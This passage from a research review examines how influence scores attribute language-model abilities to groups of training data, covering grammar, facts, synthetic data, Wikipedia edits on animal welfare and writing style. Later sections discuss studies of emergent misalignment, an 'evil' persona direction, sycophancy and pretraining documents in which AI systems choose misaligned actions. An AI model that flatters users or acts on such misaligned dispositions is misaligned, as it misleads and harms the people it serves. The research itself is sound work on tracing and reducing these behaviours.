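The influential sentences would be hard to find with any of the usual partitions. They shared only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much vocabulary with the test pairs as random sentences did. But in the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, they met parts of the rules' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For example, a sentence about television presenters who "portray themselves" provides some evidence about reflexive pronouns but lacks the relative clause that the test requires. A topic classifier would group that sentence with others about entertainment rather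 than with others of the same structure.

The effects were also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. Related phenomena affected each other more: the average loss was 2.2 points within a BLiMP category and 0.4 points across categories. Pairs in the same category shared about 12% of their influential sentences, so these groups overlap.

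The comparison favours the influence groups in one respect, because the researchers selected them for their effect on the same phenomenon they then tested. They used different sentence pairs for selection and testing, but BLiMP generates its pairs from templates with a small vocabulary. The largest drops in score were mostly on phenomena where the original models were weak, including one where they scored 31%. For these phenomena, removing a group may have changed the model's response to the templates more than its knowledge of grammar.

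### Groups defined in advance

Researchers can also use influence scores to test a group defined in advance. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and split the corpus into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. They checked whether the influence scores for relevant questions pointed to the sentences with the property. Their models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

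The approach worked reasonably well for grammar. One of the four constructions was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Filtering them out lowered the accuracy of the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Influence scores were higher on average for sentences with the target construction in most combinations of construction, method and corpus size.

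The lists of top sentences were less consistent. For the construction "there are few...", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns the figure was only 30%, even though BM25 found sentences with the right pronoun every time. Many of the remaining sentences were partly relevant, such as those with a negation but no polarity item.

Facts were harder to attribute. The group for a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" contained every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, plus sentences that mentioned only one of the two if that name was fairly rare in the corpus. Removing these groups from the training data had little effect. For facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the largest model trained on a general corpus. Of the 3,221 supported facts in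 the Wikipedia experiment, the full model answered only 261 correctly that the filtered model did not.

The influential sentences may explain this. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. A researcher who added up influence scores only over sentences that state a fact would therefore miss most of the influential text. But some of the influence of single mentions may be an artefact. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

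Removing the group of sentences for one fact could also improve answers about another. For example, a model that wrongly named Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic could choose Prague once the sentences about Warsaw were removed. Such a gain is weak evidence that the removed sentences taught anything harmful.

Results also depended on the method for estimating influence. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of the training loss, did best for grammar. TrackStar, which uses a simpler approximation, did best for facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. These results come from one random seed and one model architecture, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

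### Groups with the same average score

Two groups can have nearly the same average influence score and still affect a model differently. Jiao and Xiong (2026) showed this in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, using synthetic text, which a language model wrote or rephrased. They sorted the text into 20 clusters by embedding and drew equal-sized groups of documents from between one and 20 clusters, choosing documents so that the groups' average individual scores were nearly identical. They then measured each group's true score by training the model on that group and recording the change in loss on 128 reference examples. The true scores varied much more widely than the averages.

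Two texts can reduce a model's loss together even if neither does so alone. Suppose a model has parameters (1, 0) and its reference loss is half the squared distance to (0, 0), which is 0.5. One text has the gradient (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). With a learning rate of 1, a step on the first text alone moves the model to (0, −1), and a step on the second alone moves it to (0, 1). The loss is still 0.5 in both cases, so each text looks useless. A step on their average gradient, (1, 0), moves the model to (0, 0) and reduces the loss to zero.

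Jiao and Xiong prove that this gap between the average of the individual scores and the group's score can be at most

$$\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\sigma_G^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the reference loss, and $\sigma_G^2$ is the average squared distance of the texts' gradients from the group's average gradient. In the example, all three are 1 and the gap is 0.5, so it reaches the limit. In their experiments, the spread of gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the gap.

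This seems to conflict with Heo and colleagues' result that adding up scores goes wrong when documents are alike, but the two calculations differ. In Heo and colleagues' formula, a larger group changes the parameters more, and similar documents push them repeatedly in the same direction. Jiao and Xiong average the gradients, so the size of the step doesn't grow with the group, and similar documents cause no gap. An average over one step should be least reliable for mixed groups, such as a whole web crawl, while similarity is the greater concern when estimating the effect of removing a large group.

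They also tested whether better group scores led to better models. They selected groups by their true group scores, by the average of their individual scores and at random, then continued training a 400-million-parameter model on each selection. With groups of 5,120 sequences, the model trained on groups selected by true group score averaged 32.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for average individual scores, 30.9% for random selection and 29.7% before the extra training.

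Nearly all of the advantage of selecting by group score over selecting by individual score came from SQuAD, a reading test on which group selection scored 16.2% and individual selection 10.3%. Both averaged 34.2% on the other seven tests. With groups twice as large, the two scored the same on SQuAD, and group selection led by about half a point overall, mostly because of two other tests in which the model writes its answer freely. Jiao and Xiong conclude that multiple-choice benchmarks can hide the value of group scores. Their results fit that conclusion, but it would be premature to say how large the value is from these margins.

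The experiment does not show which clusters help a model most. It used clusters to make groups of text more or less varied, and most groups contained text from several clusters. The study also concerns which synthetic text to add to an existing model's training, so it provides little evidence about where that model's abilities came from.

### The same model under different partitions

None of these studies attributes a single trained model's abilities to data groups under several partitions. Wettig and colleagues compared clusters, topics and formats, but they trained a different model on each mixture. Peng and colleagues did the same with sources and topics. These comparisons show which partition led to a better model, but not how the attribution of one model's abilities would change with the partition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* comes closest, because it tested several kinds of group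 against the same five reference models, but its groups covered only small parts of the corpus.

The Pythia models would be good candidates for such a study, because the Pile came with source labels and the scored examples already have topics from the NVIDIA classifier. The main obstacle is that each example is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which may contain pieces of documents from several sources. Once the source labels were recovered, a researcher could sum the existing scores for each combination of source and topic without computing new gradients. The totals would show whether the late rise of science text comes only from arXiv papers and GitHub code or also from science pages in the web crawl.

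## Which groups appear to drive values and misbehaviour

A model can learn the answers to a school science test from text about science, but it may learn flattery or hostility from text on any topic. Researchers have built training sets to induce such habits, and according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one set of 4,681 "evil" samples covers 13 named subjects. Health is the largest, with 14% of the samples, followed by security, politics and science. A group of health pages would therefore contain only a seventh of this harmful text, along with all the harmless health text. A set for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is more concentrated, with 45% of its samples about politics, so a high score for politics might reflect text that agrees with people rather than text about politics.

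*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text about biological threats out of pretraining data produced models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. Studies that filtered out toxic text did not get comparable protection. The paper speculates that propensities such as toxicity don't depend on precise knowledge. If so, such propensities are also harder to trace, because many texts could have taught them.

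### Edits by Wikipedia volunteers

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, selected text by the volunteer group that wrote it, a much finer provenance label than a dataset or website name. The group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, adds sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers used revision histories to isolate the text of the group's 125 edits to 115 pages. They discarded seven empty entries, which left 118 passages, and added 118 random Wikipedia passages as controls.

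They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on these 236 documents with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. They then used MAGIC, an attribution method that works backwards through every training step, to estimate how removing each document would change the loss on two sets of queries. Eighty queries were about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's policy on eggs. The other 90 mentioned the same companies and people but were about other topics, such as the number of stores. Because the order of the training documents affects the scores, they repeated everything with five random orders.

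In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were volunteers' edits. For the general queries, edits made up four to six of the top ten, about what chance would give. The average difference in influence between edits and controls was 6 to 30 times larger on the animal-welfare queries than on the general ones. The difference on the general queries was small but statistically significant in four of the five runs, so the edits' influence was mostly, but not entirely, specific to animal welfare.

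The controls in this experiment differ from the edits in both subject and authorship. Any text about animal welfare might have worked equally well, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no animal-welfare text by other writers for comparison. A smaller experiment used closer controls, pairing 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. It scored them on Llama 3.1 8B with TrackStar, which compares gradients without retraining. Edited sections made up 68% of the top five for animal-welfare queries and 52% for general ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pairing rules out a preference for particular articles, but the paired sections still differ in subject.

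There is little evidence about the edits' effect in full pretraining. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped the largest models, and that the effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. But that estimate compares the sizes of pretraining corpora, while MAGIC measured the effect in fine-tuning, where the edits were half of the documents. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 118 passages would be about one part in 127 million of such a corpus. They also argue that news reports and press releases repeat the same information. That would strengthen what a model learns about the subject, but it would also make the edits less necessary. Measuring the edits' own contribution would require pretraining models with and without them, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar and facts.

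### Ways of writing

In a companion study, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) kept the subject fixed and varied the writing. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages on 100 animal-related topics, with each pair differing in one of ten features. For example, in the moral vocabulary pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage refers to a moral duty to free it and the other to a protocol. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds on each of two models, for a total of 200 fine-tuned models.

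The test consisted of 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. Answer $a$ sides with animal welfare, and answer $b$ acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two share nearly all their animal-related vocabulary. For a question $q$, the model's preference is

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\log p(a\mid q)-\frac{1}{n_b}\log p(b\mid q)$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the answers' lengths in tokens. The table gives the average preference after training with the feature minus the average after training without it. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant.

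| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Present rather than past | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
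| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

The tenth feature, first-person perspective, had no significant effect on either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from training text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one.

Most of Llama's positive numbers reflect a smaller drop in its preference for animal welfare, not a rise. Before fine-tuning, both models already preferred the animal-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's preference score was 0.774. Training on passages with certainty lowered it to 0.688, and training on tentative ones lowered it to 0.496. Certainty tops the Llama column because confident text lowered the score less. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives and severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point. On Mistral, six of the seven features with positive numbers raised the score above its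 starting point, though only moral vocabulary did so by a wide margin.

Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC on the same kind of pairs. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. Two passages that differ in one feature have almost the same gradient, so random differences in training order have a larger effect than the difference between the passages.

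They also measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted animal-welfare queries. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these nearly vanished when the paired passages used the same animal-related words, so the models had learned the vocabulary rather than the stance. This weakens the Wikipedia study, because its MAGIC scores also measure the loss on queries, many of which contain the words "animal welfare". Its influential edits may have done little more than make those words easier to predict.

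The two studies also seem to disagree about concrete writing, but they measured different things and looked at different kinds of detail. The Wikipedia edits that most consistently ranked highest contained specific, dated commitments, such as a promise about cage-free eggs. In the companion study, concrete description, such as the sound of claws on metal, weakened the stance.

### Groups from sparse autoencoders

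A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme such as tax law. Documents that activate the same feature can form a group, which can span several sources and, unlike a gradient cluster, gets a readable name.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined these groups with a new target for influence scores. The usual target is the loss on a particular response, so the score also reflects whatever else the response mentions. They replaced it with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

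$$f_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer for text $x$, and $v$ is a direction that represents a trait, in this case an "evil" persona. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad text makes a model misbehave more widely. The datasets covered extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and half of each dataset was harmless. A language model rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were.

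The researchers compared the two targets on one response from the model trained on opinions. The user had asked about revenge, and the model recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. When the researchers added up ordinary influence scores by feature, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the concept as the target, the top groups concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society, and nearly all of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

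Both analyses used the same features, so the improvement came from the target, not the grouping. A source or topic partition might well improve in the same way. The paper also reports that the top feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher with the concept target than with the ordinary one, but that ratio means little because one score measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss. The autoencoder came from Gemma 3 9B, so the groups reflect how that model represents text, and it was not the model under study.

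Kowal and colleagues then removed whole feature groups from the opinions data and retrained. Removing groups chosen by concept influence changed the evil rating more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence, and the difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The top fifth of groups covered 70% of the examples when ranked by concept influence and about 50% when ranked by ordinary influence, so the removals were not small or narrowly targeted. The experiment also used fine-tuning data that was half harmful, which is very different from a web corpus.

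*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searches a million web documents, sampled equally across topics, for those that most strongly activate persona features linked to misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, 9 of the 29 selected features could induce misalignment when artificially strengthened. The documents stand in for the model's pretraining data, which is not public, and a strong activation does not show that the model learned the feature from similar text.

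### Adding and removing pretraining text

Retraining gives firmer evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. For one model they removed such text using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For two others they kept everything and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's.

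Before any fine-tuning, they tested the models on scenarios that each had one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
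| Synthetic aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first change treats AI as a topic, and the result suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model somewhat worse. The two additions are also about AI but differ in stance. Aligned documents cut misaligned choices by 36 points in the covered scenarios, while misaligned ones raised them by 6 points there and had no effect in other scenarios. A single score for "text about AI" could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which depictions the group contained. Tice and colleagues trained each model once and used a simple measure of behaviour, a choice between two written options.

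Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used a source as the unit. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to a quarter of the corpus. The model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 out of 100 on a toxicity test, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone. Mild steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a toxic direction as it generates text, reduced these scores to 16.3 and 36.3 respectively. The researchers argue that toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress. Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers, without steering, also left the model trained with 4chan data less toxic, at 27.5 against 38.9.

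So 4chan data made the model more toxic before the later treatment and less toxic after it. Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. After identical fine-tuning, the model pretrained with extra misaligned documents chose misaligned actions less often than the model with unchanged pretraining data. Anyone attributing a behaviour to a group of pretraining text therefore needs to state the stage of training at which the effect was measured, as well as what replaces that text in the comparison.

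*Safety Pretraining* (2025) gives each document a harm score, the higher of two classifiers' ratings. Grouping documents by this score puts text of similar severity together, whatever its source or subject. Anyone who removes the high-scoring documents should test the model after fine-tuning as well as before. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies, including one by Li and colleagues, in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to attack if their pretraining data had excluded harmful text.

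### Resemblance as a substitute for retraining

Other researchers score data by how strongly it expresses a behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) did this for sycophancy in three families of open models, comparing named datasets and stages of training. They took the average difference in activations between answers that agree with a user's stated opinion and answers that don't, then measured how far each training example points in that direction. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of instructions and answers, not the preference data (human or automated judgements) usually blamed for sycophancy. Tests of saved checkpoints supported this, since the models were about as sycophantic before the preference stage as at the end.

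The dataset ranking is weaker evidence than the evidence from the checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues say that their scores do not establish causes. The highest-scoring data often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly pick up a cheerful tone. Pretraining text scored lowest in every family, yet the base models agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Part of the low score may come from comparing plain web text with chat transcripts. The researchers subtract the overall average from every score, but that cannot remove a difference between formats.

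Kowal and colleagues' results show another way resemblance can mislead. Their simplest method, which also projects each example onto a trait direction, ran about 20 times faster than influence scores. It worked well for extreme opinions and bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes. A wrong calculation doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them makes a model behave badly.

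A correlation between pretraining data and a model's values does not show that the data caused them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) grouped text by political leaning in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found that stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, even before fine-tuning, but they did not retrain any model without one side's text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in a model's moral reasoning to its training data and warns that the matches may reflect how an argument is worded rather than where the model learned it.

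### The same cases under other groupings

Nobody has rescored these experiments with the data grouped differently. The table lists what each kind of group would probably have shown, and every entry is an inference unless marked "tested".

| Case | Source label | Topic cluster | Feature group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | Edits and controls both count as Wikipedia, so no contrast | Separates the edits, because only they concern animal welfare | Much the same as the topic cluster |
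| Ways of writing | One source, so no contrast | Little contrast, since each topic has passages with and without the feature | Separates hedged from assertive text if the autoencoder has such features |
| "Evil" fine-tuning | Harmful and harmless halves share a dataset name | Both halves mostly fall together | Separates them by theme (tested) |
| Depictions of AI | Natural text is spread over many websites | One group for AI (tested with blocked terms) | May separate good conduct from bad |
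| 4chan | Isolates the posts (tested) | Mixes them with other political text | Joins them with insults from other sources |

The topic column is least certain for 4chan. Clusters of general web text predicted sentiment fairly well in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, so a fine enough clustering might separate abusive posts from news articles on the same events. Clustering would probably do worse at separating aligned from misaligned depictions of AI, because Tice and colleagues' documents usually describe both the action the AI takes and the one it rejects, so the two kinds of story would use nearly the same words. Tice and colleagues have released their synthetic documents, so anyone could test this by embedding and clustering them, without training a language model.

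Feature groups may also look better in fine-tuning than they would in pretraining. The themes that Kowal and colleagues' method found, such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, are themselves topics. In their dataset, almost every text that activated these features was harmful. In a web corpus the same features would also respond to history lessons, court reports and articles that debunk conspiracies, so a group built on them would mix harmful and harmless text much as a topic does. One possible remedy is to choose the features before clustering. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) kept only features related to reasoning and sorted 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by how they were written. Someone could do the same with features for contempt or deference, if the autoencoder has learned them.
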